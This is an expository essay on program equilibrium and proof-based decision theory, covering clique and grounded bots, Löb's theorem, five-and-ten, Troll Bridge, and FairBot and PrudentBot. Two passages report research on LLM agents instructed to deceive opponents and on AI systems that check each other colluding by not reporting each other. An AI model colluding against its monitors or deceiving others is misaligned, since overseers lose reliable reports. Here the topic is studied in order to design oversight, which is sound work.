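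The argument shows that no program can correctly predict every program, because each predictor gives a wrong answer, or never gives one, for at least one program. It does not show that there is a program that no predictor can predict correctly. If `predictor` halts, a second predictor can run `contrary` and report the result. The second predictor has its own contrary program, which the first may predict correctly.

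The argument also doesn't show that the predictor in Newcomb's problem is impossible, since that predictor only has to be right about the agents it meets. Suppose each of them finishes within a million steps. A predictor can run any of them for a million steps and report what it returns. The contrary program for this predictor takes more than a million steps because it has to run the predictor first, so it isn't one of the agents. A predictor can also be right about every agent that lacks its code, or decline to answer in some cases and be right in the rest. (Reflective oracles avoid the contradiction differently, by randomising where no definite answer is consistent.) But an agent that can finish running the predictor before it chooses is much like Neal's philosophy student, who could in effect see into both boxes.

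Related limits apply when two programs play each other. Nachbar and Zame show in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* that some computable strategies in a repeated game have no computable best response.

### Program games and comparing texts

One objection to updateless decision theory involved two people who each write a program to play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the code hidden from the other side. In a *program game*, by contrast, the programs can read each other's code. Each player submits a program instead of choosing an act. The programs receive each other's text and return acts, which determine the payoffs. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gave the standard definition of stability for such games. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs, one for each player, such that no player could get a higher expected payoff by submitting a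 different program while the others stayed the same. It is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs.

Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma compares texts:

```
def clique(opponent):
    if opponent == own_text():
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

Oesterheld recounts that McAfee in 1984, Howard in 1988 and Rubinstein in 1998 had already described the same program. In the game used earlier, players get 10 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 11 and the other gets 0. Two players who both submit this program therefore get 10 each. If one of them submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who deviated gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to deviate.

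Only the people who submit the programs deliberate, and they face a different problem from the two copies in the earlier dilemma. When a player changes her program, the opponent's program reads the new text and may act differently because of it. Her choice therefore has an ordinary causal effect on what the opponent's program does, and a follower of CDT who expects the other player to submit `clique` should submit it too. Program games give the players a way to commit themselves in public, which the original dilemma lacked, so they don't settle the dispute about copies.

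Text comparison is fragile. In a podcast interview, *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld points out that an extra space can break it, as can writing "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate" in place of "if they are equal, cooperate; otherwise defect". Two such programs defect against each other although their programmers had the same intention. People can agree on a text if they talk beforehand, but probably not if they write their programs independently. Oesterheld also recalls a cruder problem from a tournament around 2014. Many entries searched the opponent's code for particular words, and the winner, as he remembers it, contained the words and defected anyway.

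Nakayama, in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, extends Howard's program to recognise programs that are similar rather than identical, and obtains cooperation among a wider class of programs. This approach has a limit, because no program can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike. A program that could do so could also decide which programs halt, which is impossible.

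### Simulating the opponent, with a random stop

A program can avoid comparing texts by running the opponent's program and copying the result:

```
def fair(opponent):
    return run(opponent, fair)
```

Here `run(opponent, fair)` runs the opponent's program with the text of `fair` as its input. Spaces and variable names no longer matter, because `fair` responds only to what the opponent's program returns. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects. It would also work well if the player using it had to submit first, since the second player would then do best by submitting a program that cooperates with it. But if both players submit `fair`, the first copy runs the second, which runs the first, and so on without end, so neither copy ever returns an act.

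This regress arises because each program waits for the other's output, not because of self-reference in the text. Each program is finite, and `clique` refers to its own text without trouble.

Tennenholtz avoids the problem by restricting players to a language without loops, in which every program halts. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, keeps the simulation and adds a random stop. His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise does what the opponent's program does against it:

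```
def grounded(opponent):
    if random() < epsilon:
        return "cooperate"
    return run(opponent, grounded)
```

Suppose both players submit this program. Each run stops with probability ε and otherwise starts one more, so the chance that the chain has more than n runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ. This shrinks to zero as n grows, so the program halts with probability 1. The expected number of runs is

1 + (1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + … = 1/ε

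With ε = 0.01, the average is 100 runs, and the chance of needing more than 500 is under 1%. The first run to stop returns "cooperate", and all the runs above it copy that answer. Both players therefore cooperate with certainty, even though neither program has examined the other's text.

To see when this is an equilibrium, suppose one player submits `grounded` and the other submits some program that cooperates against it with probability c. The simulated copy of that program receives the same input as the real one, so it cannot behave differently because it is a simulation. The `grounded` program therefore cooperates with probability

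d = ε + (1 − ε)c

With payoffs 10, 0, 11 and 1, defecting is worth exactly 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, and the other player's cooperation is worth exactly 10. The deviator's expected payoff is therefore 1 + 10d − c, and substituting for d gives

1 + 10ε + (9 − 10ε)c

If ε is below 0.9, this rises with c, so the deviator does best by always cooperating, for a payoff of 10. Always defecting yields 1 + 10ε. For the payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1 that Oesterheld uses, the limit on ε is 2/3 by the same reasoning. These calculations assume that a program that never halts counts as defecting, or that the rules exclude it, so a player cannot gain by submitting one.

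A smaller ε makes `grounded` harder to exploit but slower. At ε = 0.01, a program that always defects gets an average of 1.1 against it, while `grounded` gets 0.99. Filan objects that two such programs spend a long time calling each other to no purpose. Oesterheld suggests that a clever compiler could recognise this pattern and draw the simulation depth at random, without carrying out the calls.

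Oesterheld compares his program to *tit for tat*, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The random stop corresponds to the first round, and each level of simulation above it corresponds to a later round. The same method turns other strategies for two-player repeated games into programs for a single round, if those strategies depend only on the opponent's last move.

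The program also cooperates with an opponent that cooperates unconditionally, though defecting would score 11 instead of 10. Filan finds this a pity, but Oesterheld is less sure, because the opponent's author may be using a mixed strategy, picking at random from a list of programs. Suppose the first program on the list always cooperates, and each later one cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the one before it. A program that defects against the first gains 1 there, but loses at least 9 whenever it meets the second. This is a good reason for caution about opponents written by a strategic person, but a poor one for cooperating with a rock that has "cooperate" painted on it. A program that meets both would need some way to tell them apart.

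A program can also look for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, as the programs in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz et al., 2014) do. Oesterheld shows that `grounded` cooperates with several such programs, so programs that use different methods need not defect against each other.

### Which outcomes program equilibria can support

Program equilibria can produce many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz proves that some program equilibrium produces a given set of payoffs if and only if the payoffs are *feasible* and *individually rational*. Payoffs are feasible if the players could obtain them by each independently choosing an act or a probability for each act. They are individually rational if each player gets at least her *threat point*, the lowest payoff the others can hold her to when she responds as well as she can. The proof generalises `clique`.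 Every player submits the same text, which assigns each player a part and specifies a punishment for anyone whose program differs. The punishment holds the deviator to her threat point, so she cannot gain by deviating.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma the threat point is 1, because a player who faces certain defection does best by defecting. Players can therefore sustain an outcome in which one always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time, which gives them 6 and 10.4 respectively. They cannot sustain one in which one always cooperates and the other always defects, because the cooperator would get 0 and could guarantee at least 1 by defecting. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, for example when both players submit programs that always defect. The theorem shows which outcomes players can sustain, but it gives no reason to expect the good ones rather than the bad ones.

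Fortnow gets a wider range of outcomes by allowing arbitrary programs and discounting payoffs by running time. He multiplies a player's payoff by δᵗ, where t is the number of steps her program took and δ is slightly less than 1, and a player whose program never halts gets nothing. Players can then also correlate their acts, as if both had seen the same coin toss, and some games that otherwise have no equilibrium gain one. Suppose two players each name a whole number, the player with the larger number wins $100, and a tie splits the money. This game has no ordinary equilibrium, because a player can always do better by naming a larger number. In Fortnow's solution, each program names 1 if the other has the expected text. If not, it simulates the other and names a number one higher than the other's. A deviator's program either halts and loses or runs forever, so it earns nothing, while two players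 who follow the plan get almost $50 each.

Simulation is harder with three or more players. With three, a program like `grounded` stops at once with probability ε and otherwise simulates both opponents, so each run starts 2(1 − ε) others on average. If ε is below one half, this average is more than one, and the simulations may multiply forever. Simulating one opponent chosen at random doesn't always help. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a game in which player 1 can punish either opponent separately, but players 2 and 3 can punish only by defecting, which hurts both other players. If player 2 defects in player 1's simulation, it may be because player 2's program simulated player 3 and found a defection, so player 1 cannot tell whom to punish.

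Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs a shared sequence of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers that come before the first one below ε. If there are none, it acts at once. Otherwise it runs all the programs, itself included, on shortened versions of the sequence. Every simulation starts nearer to the stopping point than the run that started it, so the whole tree of simulations is finite. Programs of this kind can support any feasible payoffs strictly above the players' threat points. Simulation is robust to differences in wording, but Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness it cannot reach every outcome that text comparison can.

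### Open-source games with language models and learned parameters

Until recently, nearly all work on program games (also called *open-source games*) concerned programs that researchers had written by hand. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write them. They first tested whether models could understand such code, using 239 published strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model had to predict from the code whether a strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% of the time when they scrambled every name in the code. Much stronger models have appeared since then, so current models can probably do at least this well.

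In the main experiment, two agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for ten rounds of play, saw the results and each other's code, and rewrote their programs. They repeated this process for a total of ten times. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. They played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about collecting coins on a grid. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents more often than the others did, but didn't earn much more than their opponents. In a simulation of evolution based on the average payoffs, the agents told only to maximise their payoff took over in the coin game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones.

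It is unclear how much of the cooperation depended on programs reading each other's code. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first of the ten versions, and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved towards simple variants of tit for tat, which need only the record of past moves. Program equilibrium is most striking in a game played once, because repeated play already lets players reward and punish each other. The equilibria are also approximate, because the simulation compared three types of agent rather than every program a player might submit.

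Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, study a single round and replace programs with numbers. Each player i chooses a parameter θᵢ and cooperates with probability σ(θᵢ + γθⱼ), where θⱼ is the other player's parameter and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The coupling γ measures how strongly each player's behaviour depends on the other's parameter. There is no regress because each player's behaviour depends on the other's parameter, not on the other's behaviour.

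Each player then uses gradient ascent, changing her parameter in small steps in whichever direction raises her own payoff. Near θ = 0, where each player cooperates half the time, σ has a slope of 1/4. If a player raises her parameter by a small amount h, her own probability of cooperating rises by h/4 and the other player's by γh/4. With payoffs 10, 0, 11 and 1, the change in her own probability lowers her expected payoff by h/4, and the change in the other player's raises it by 10γh/4. She therefore moves towards cooperation if γ is greater than 0.1 and towards defection if it is smaller. Todorov and colleagues derive the general formula for this threshold, and in their simulations of four standard games, learning switched direction close to the predicted threshold.

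The result depends heavily on the fixed coupling. In Tennenholtz's game the players write the rule by which their programs respond to each other, but here the rule is given, and for γ above zero it rewards a player for becoming more cooperative. In another version in the paper, the players learn the rule using a small neural network. Players who started above the threshold reached cooperation, but players who started with no coupling did not reliably reach it. So selfish learning can preserve a useful dependence on the other player's parameters, but may well fail to create one.

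Cooperation between programs is sometimes unwelcome. For example, two AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work may each do better by their own goals if neither reports the other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) models this kind of collusion as mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that act on what they can prove about an opponent within a limited length of proof. The paper settles an open question about how two such programs behave against each other. Its outcomes are theorems checked in the proof language Lean, some of which depend on unproved assumptions about the lengths of proofs.

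Duclaux and colleagues also drop the assumption that programs see each other's full text. Each program receives a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be, and a designer controls how informative that distribution is. If the distribution always puts probability 1 on the true program, the result is an ordinary program game. If it is the same whatever the opponent submits, submitting a program amounts to choosing an act in the original game. Between these extremes, greater transparency increased both the cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the cooperation that emerged in simulated evolution. The experiments cover only the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they suggest that a designer who wants AI systems to report on each other should limit what each can learn about the other.

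## Choosing by proof about one's own output

A program that simulates its opponent may wait forever for an answer. A proof can establish what a program returns without running it, and a program can look for proofs about itself as well as about others. Slepnev's agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* chooses its act this way. It doesn't need to know where the world program calls it, so it can handle cases like Nesov's, in which the predictor runs different code that returns the same value. In outline:

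```
def agent():
    best_act, best_payoff = None, -infinity
    for proof in all_proofs(max_length):
        if proof.shows("agent() == A implies world() == U"):
            if U > best_payoff:
                best_act, best_payoff = A, U
    return best_act
```

The agent has the source code of both `agent` and `world`. The third line goes through every valid proof of up to `max_length` symbols in a fixed formal system, usually *Peano arithmetic* (PA). PA is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and it can also express statements about programs because a number can encode a program's text. The fourth line keeps only proofs that link some act A to some payoff U. The fifth and sixth lines record the largest U so far and the act linked to it, and the last line returns that act.

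In Newcomb's problem, the world program returns 1,000,000 if `agent()` returns "one box" and 1,000 if it returns "both boxes". Each of these conditionals has a short proof from the text of the world program alone. The agent finds both proofs, compares 1,000,000 with 1,000, and takes one box.

The agent takes one box, so the premise "agent() == both boxes" is false. In logic, a conditional with a false premise is true, so taking both boxes "implies" a payoff of 5,000,000. If the agent found a proof of this conditional, it would take both boxes. The premise would then be true and the world program would return 1,000, so PA would have proved a falsehood. PA proves only truths, so no such proof exists. The agent can always safely act on the conditional with the largest U, because doing so makes its premise true.

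A commenter under the post extended the argument to the act not taken. If PA proved two different payoffs for taking both boxes, it would also prove that the agent does not take both boxes, and therefore prove any payoff for taking them, including one large enough to make the agent do so. So each act has only one provable payoff, as long as the length limit allows these extra steps. The agent cannot use this argument to predict its own choice, because the argument depends on PA being consistent, which PA cannot prove. Tracing the agent's whole search step by step does give a proof of what it will do, but that proof is longer than the limit.

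Benja Fallenstein pointed out that this guarantees the agent the payoff it expects from the act it takes, but not that it is right about what the other act would have paid. Suppose that act 1 pays 1,000 and act 2 pays 5, and that the agent relies on some source of true conditionals other than proof. The source supplies "act 1 implies 1" and "act 2 implies 5", so the agent takes act 2 and receives 5. Both conditionals are true, the first because its premise is false. In Fallenstein's own version, the source is a probability function that assigns 99% to each conditional, and scoring it for accuracy would not reveal anything wrong. So how an agent arrives at its beliefs about its acts matters, as well as whether they are true. The next difficulty is that even valid proof can be a bad way to arrive at them.

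### Löb's theorem

Write □P for "PA proves P". One might expect PA to prove □P → P for every statement P, since whatever PA proves is true. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it does so only for statements it can prove anyway:

If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

A short proof follows the same steps as the one in Critch (2016), *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, without the limits on length:

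1. By the kind of construction that lets a program rebuild its own text, there is a sentence S for which PA proves S ↔ (□S → P). In effect, S is "if this sentence is provable, then P".
2. PA therefore proves S → (□S → P). It can also prove that this is provable, and from proofs of an implication and its premise one gets a proof of the conclusion. So PA proves □S → (□□S → □P).
3. Checking a proof is a finite calculation that PA can reproduce, so PA proves □S → □□S. With step 2, this gives □S → □P.
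4. By assumption PA proves □P → P, so it proves □S → P.
5. But □S → P is equivalent to S, so PA has proved S.
6. Since S has a proof, PA proves □S, and step 4 then gives P.

If P is "0 = 1", then □P → P means that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this only if it also proves 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which is why Slepnev's agent cannot establish that its own reasoning is consistent.

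### The five-and-ten problem

In the choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, the world program returns the amount taken. An agent that searches for proofs can still choose the wrong bill, as Benson-Tilsen (2014) shows in *UDT with Known Search Order*. His agent has a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that reports whether any given program halts. The agent can find out whether a statement has a proof by asking the oracle whether a program that searches for one halts. For each act, the agent tries the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one provable in PA. It then takes the act with the highest recorded payoff.

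Suppose that it tries 5 first for the five-dollar bill and 0 first for the ten. PA can then reason as follows:

1. Taking the five implies a payoff of 5. This is provable, so the agent records 5 for the five.
2. Suppose it is provable that the agent takes the five.
3. Then it is provable that the agent does not take the ten, and so that taking the ten implies a payoff of 0, since a false premise implies anything.
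4. The agent tries 0 first for the ten, so it records 0 and never gets as far as 10.
5. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the five.

PA has now proved that if PA proves that the agent takes the five, then the agent takes the five. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent takes the five, so the agent takes it. The proof that the ten pays 0 is a *spurious proof*. It is valid, but it exists only because the agent will not take the ten.

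The fourth step depends on the order of the search. If the argument worked for every order, PA could prove in the same way that the agent takes the ten, a contradiction. Slepnev's original agent avoids this problem because it keeps the largest payoff it finds. Even if it finds a proof that the ten pays 0, it still takes the ten, provided it also finds the proof that the ten pays 10 within its length limit.

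Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, credits Fallenstein with first noticing the problem and writes a complete program that has it. In the program, a separate searcher gives the agent a proof, and the agent acts on it if it is valid and shows some act to be best. The searcher looks for a proof of the statement X, that if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it does not take the five it gets at most 5. If X is provable, the searcher supplies the proof and the agent takes the five. X is then true, because the agent gets 5 and the premise of the second half is false. So PA proves that if X is provable then X is true, and by Löb's theorem it proves X.

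That searcher is built to mislead the agent, but an ordinary one could mislead it too. Suppose the world program carries out a long calculation before it pays the 10. A proof that taking the ten yields 10 has to follow the whole calculation, while the spurious proof can ignore it. A searcher that tries short proofs first may therefore find the spurious one first. If the calculation ended in 0 instead of 10, the same spurious proof would lead the agent to the right choice for the wrong reason.

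### Playing chicken, and what it costs

Nesov proposed a repair, and Slepnev (2011) sets it out in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. The agent follows three rules:

1. If PA proves that the agent does not take some act, take that act at once.
2. Otherwise, find for each act a payoff that PA proves the act implies. If some act has none, give up.
3. Take the act with the highest payoff.

The agent never acts on the first rule, known as "playing chicken with the universe", because doing so would mean that PA had proved something false. But the rule blocks the third step of the five-and-ten derivation, where PA proves that the agent does not take the ten, because an agent with this rule would then take the ten. It also guarantees that each act has only one provable payoff. If PA proved that one-boxing pays both 42 and 1,000,000, it would also prove that the agent does not one-box, and the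 agent would immediately one-box.

The oracle removes the need for a length limit, which Slepnev calls a "magic constant" because nothing in the world program determines what it should be. The agent now takes whichever act PA proves to be best, if there is one, but nobody can run such an agent.

Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfying for other reasons. The agent seems to undermine its own self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study the wider question of when agents preserve their properties over time. Löb's theorem was a serious obstacle for agents that must prove that their actions meet some standard. The paper works instead with agents that maximize expected utility, including several versions of UDT.

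Still, Benson-Tilsen proves that agents of his kind need something like the chicken rule. For each act, such an agent records either the true payoff or the first payoff it tried. With two acts and no ties, it picks the worse act exactly when that act's true payoff and the first payoff it tries for that act are both higher than the first payoff it tries for the better act. In the example above, both payoffs for the worse act are 5, and the first payoff tried for taking the ten is 0. The agent is safe from this mistake, whatever the true payoffs are, exactly when the first payoff it tries for every act is at least as high as any possible outcome. If PA could rule out an act, the agent would then record that high payoff for it and take it, which is the chicken rule in another form.

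The agent in Soares and Fallenstein (2014), *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, goes through the outcomes from best to worst and performs the first act that provably leads to the outcome it is considering. This method gives a usable account of what an agent could do when the agent is reasoning about itself, but not when it is advising another program. Suppose a program always returns "Low", and the acts High, Medium and Low pay 3, 2 and 1. Peano arithmetic proves that the program never returns "Medium", so it also proves that if the program returns "Medium", the payoff is 3, and the method may recommend Medium. The program will not act on the recommendation, so nothing prevents the spurious proof.

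Later researchers restated such agents in *provability logic*, which treats "it is provable that" as an operator and leaves out the other details of PA. Searching from the best outcome down still finds the act with the best provable outcome, but this is optimal only relative to what PA can prove. Suppose that act 2 always yields 5, and that act 1 yields 10 unless PA proves that the agent does not take act 1, in which case it yields 0. An agent that took act 1 would get 10, since PA never proves anything false. But a proof that act 1 yields 10 would also prove that if the agent provably does not take act 1, then it does not take it. By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove that the agent does not take act 1, although an agent that found the first proof would take it. So there is no such proof, and the agent takes act 2 and gets 5. This problem can reasonably be called unfair, because the outcome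 depends on what is provable about the agent as well as on what it does.

### When the agent can simulate its predictor

More computing power can also make an agent do worse. In a version of Newcomb's problem due to Gary Drescher, called *agent simulates predictor*, the predictor understands how the agent reasons but cannot run it in full, while the agent can run the predictor. *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* describes a formal model by Slepnev. The predictor reasons in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove that PA proves only truths. It looks for proofs up to some length about what the agent will do, and fills the opaque box only if it proves that the agent will take one box. The agent reasons only in PA but has no limit on proof length. It looks for a proof that some act pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes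 the first act it finds such a proof for.

The predictor's search is finite, so PA can reproduce it and prove either that the box is full or that it is empty. If it is full, PA proves that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000. If it is empty, the highest payoff PA can prove for any action is $1,000, also for taking both. The agent therefore takes both boxes either way. ZFC has a short proof of this, which the predictor finds. It then leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

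The result changes if the two exchange methods, so that the predictor searches for proofs in PA without limit and the agent searches for proofs in ZFC up to some large length. The agent cannot reproduce an endless search, so it cannot calculate the prediction and treat it as settled. But ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does. It follows that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, so the agent takes one box and gets the money.

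A commenter on the post argues that two-boxing may be correct in the first case, because the agent's axioms do not establish that the predictor's axioms are consistent. This is a fair defence of an agent with no reason to trust its predictor, but it is less convincing for one that ought to trust it. The commenter is also uneasy that PA proves that one-boxing pays $0 and does not prove that it pays $1,000,000. Choosing a policy in advance does not obviously help, because the agent deduces the prediction without observing anything.

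Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, also devised by Slepnev, in which the same thing happens to an agent playing against a person. Each player writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the sum is at most 10, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The person has heard that the agent is a very good predictor, and so writes 9. The agent simulates the person, sees the 9, and writes 1. The agent is the better predictor but gets only $1 because it takes the person's number as given.

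### Troll Bridge

Playing chicken blocks the five-and-ten derivation, but an agent that does it can still make the wrong choice because of Löb's theorem. In Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which presents results by Sam Eisenstat, an agent can cross a bridge for a payoff of 10 or take a worse route for 0. A troll blows up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In the first version, the troll blows it up if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. PA is consistent, so crossing would yield 10.

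Take a simple agent that crosses if and only if PA proves that crossing pays 10. The chicken rule is implicit here, because if PA proved that the agent does not cross, it would also prove that crossing pays 10, and the agent would cross. PA can reason as follows:

1. Suppose it is provable that crossing pays −10, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it is also provable that crossing pays 10. Together, the two theorems imply that it does not cross.
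3. But PA can check the proof that made the agent cross, so it is also provable that the agent does cross. PA is therefore inconsistent.
4. So the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing pays −10.

PA proves that if crossing the bridge provably yields −10, then it does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing yields −10, so the agent does not cross.

Refusing to cross is defensible here, because the agent cannot prove that its own logic is consistent. Demski objects to the conditional that crossing would lead to disaster, because the agent is certain of it when one would expect it to be unsure. The reasoning resembles EDT's advice to Cheryl about bananas. The agent avoids crossing because crossing would be a symptom of inconsistent logic, as if staying put could affect whether its logic is consistent.

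A commenter thought the reasoning was sane, because the agent would cross only if it had proved its own consistency, and only an inconsistent agent could prove that. Demski compares the case to chess. A player considering a move should work out what follows from it on the board, without assuming that anyone who made the move must be mad and would play badly from then on. Otherwise a move can look insane just because the player avoids it. This seems right about chess, where the consequences of a move do not depend on why someone made it. The commenter has a better case in Troll Bridge, where what happens after crossing does depend on why the agent crossed.

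The defence is weaker when the agent can balance risks. In a second version, the agent assigns probabilities to its acts, crosses if it gives crossing a probability of zero, and otherwise maximizes expected utility. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the zero-probability rule. If the agent were certain that crossing had a utility of −10, only that rule could make it cross, so crossing would have a utility of −10. Löb's theorem turns this conditional into certainty that crossing has a utility of −10, so the agent refuses. This looks like a plain mistake, because the agent would refuse even if an explosion had a utility of only −0.000001 and a safe crossing had a utility of 10, however unlikely it thought an explosion was overall.

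Forcing the agent to experiment does not help if the troll also punishes experimental crossings. A learner that discovers proofs gradually may cross safely for a long time, then find the Löbian argument and stop. A learner that relies only on experience can keep crossing if it starts out optimistic enough.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives an earlier form of the problem, without the troll, as a counterexample to Scott Garrabrant's idea that proof length could separate the real consequences of an act from the spurious ones. Demski sees a problem whether or not the agent uses the chicken rule, because dropping the rule brings back spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls, and keeping it leaves arguments like this one in place. Demski doesn't suggest that real agents will often meet such trolls, and allows that the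 problem may just be too hard. Still, the problem is strong evidence that provable implication is the wrong account of what would happen if the agent acted differently.

### FairBot and PrudentBot

The same theorem helps two proof-searching programs when they play the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a program called *FairBot* cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. PA proves only truths, so no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

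FairBot also cooperates with a copy of itself, as Slepnev first proved. This result is less obvious, because each copy seems to wait for proof that the other will cooperate, which suggests that both searches fail and both copies defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what happens in a version of this case, and all of them either gave the wrong answer at first or gave an invalid argument for the right one. Suppose two people write FairBot separately. Let A be "the first program cooperates with the second" and B "the second program cooperates with the first".

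1. By the definition of FairBot, PA proves □A → B and □B → A.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then so are A and B separately. So PA proves □(A and B) → (□A and □B), and by step 1 it proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Each program therefore finds its proof and cooperates. Unlike Oesterheld's `grounded`, FairBot needs no random stop. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects if it finds none, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are not symmetric, even though they might seem equally self-consistent.

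The argument depends only on what the programs do, so they can be written in different programming languages. They can even use different formal systems, including ones that contradict each other, if both contain a common core in which the argument works. Two FairBots also form a program equilibrium. With payoffs 10, 0, 11 and 1, a player who switches to another program gets 10 if that program provably cooperates with FairBot and at most 1 otherwise. FairBot remains a standard example, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives this equilibrium again in an appendix.

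FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and so gets 10 when it could have had 11 by defecting. *PrudentBot* avoids this. It cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs PA+1 to cooperate with FairBot, because FairBot defects against DefectBot only if PA does not prove that DefectBot cooperates, and PA cannot prove that it has no such proof.

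Provability logic gives a mechanical way to work out these matches. One evaluates each statement at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on, counting "P is provable" as true at a level if P is true at every lower level. Everything counts as provable at level 0, because there are no lower levels. Each program's act eventually stops changing from one level to the next, and that final act is what the program really does. For PrudentBot's second condition, one ignores level 0, because PA counts as inconsistent there.

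| Program and opponent | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| FairBot against DefectBot | cooperate | defect | defect |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | cooperate | cooperate | defect |

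If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, the second condition would include level 0. At level 0, PrudentBot cooperates even with DefectBot, so it would fail its own second condition at level 1 and end up defecting against itself.

The test against DefectBot is essential because a program of this type that considers only how the opponent treats *it* must cooperate with CooperateBot if it cooperates with FairBot. Both provably cooperate with it, so it cannot distinguish them. To defend exploiting CooperateBot, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the example of a person with a cold deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus could have mutated into something worse and did not, so in a sense it "cooperated", but nobody thinks they owe it anything in return.

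That example is persuasive about viruses, but it does not show that PrudentBot is the best program to submit. A program called TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot. The later programs in Oesterheld's list cause a similar problem because they reward cooperation with the unconditional cooperator. More generally, whenever two programs of this type behave differently against some third program, there is another that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Any program of this type that defects against DefectBot also fails to cooperate with the slowest versions of FairBot, which reason in stronger systems. So no program is best against every opponent, though PrudentBot does well against those one would expect to meet.

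### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as defined so far may search forever. Critch's FairBotₖ always stops because it checks only proofs of at most k characters. It cooperates if one of them shows that the opponent will cooperate. If k is too small, it finds no such proof and defects, but Critch shows that two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate when k is large enough.

The proof requires a version of Löb's theorem that keeps track of length. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, such as "FairBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ", and write □ₙP for "P has a proof of at most n characters". The theorem concerns a limit f(k) on the length of proofs:

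If PA proves that □p(k) with limit f(k) implies p(k), for every k, then PA proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

The limit f(k) must grow sufficiently faster than the logarithm of k. FairBotₖ satisfies the assumption with f(k) = k, because it is defined to cooperate if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its copy cooperates.

The Löbian argument can be carried out once for all k together, which gives a single proof of fixed length that covers every large k. Applying it to a particular k adds little more than the characters needed to write k down, and the number of digits in k grows only as its logarithm. When k is large, the proof is therefore far shorter than k characters, so a search up to that length finds it. The argument also needs PA to describe its own proofs, which makes them longer, but Critch expects this to multiply their length only by a constant in a well-designed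 system.

Critch extends the result to programs that are not copies. A program is *fair* if it cooperates whenever there is a short enough proof that its opponent cooperates. The limit on the proof's length is k plus an allowance that grows with the length of the opponent's code. If the allowance grows fast enough, any two fair programs cooperate once their limits are large enough. This is much more robust than comparing program texts, but it is far from practical, because even if a short proof exists, the number of texts a blind search has to examine grows exponentially with their length. Oesterheld's `grounded` needs much less computation.

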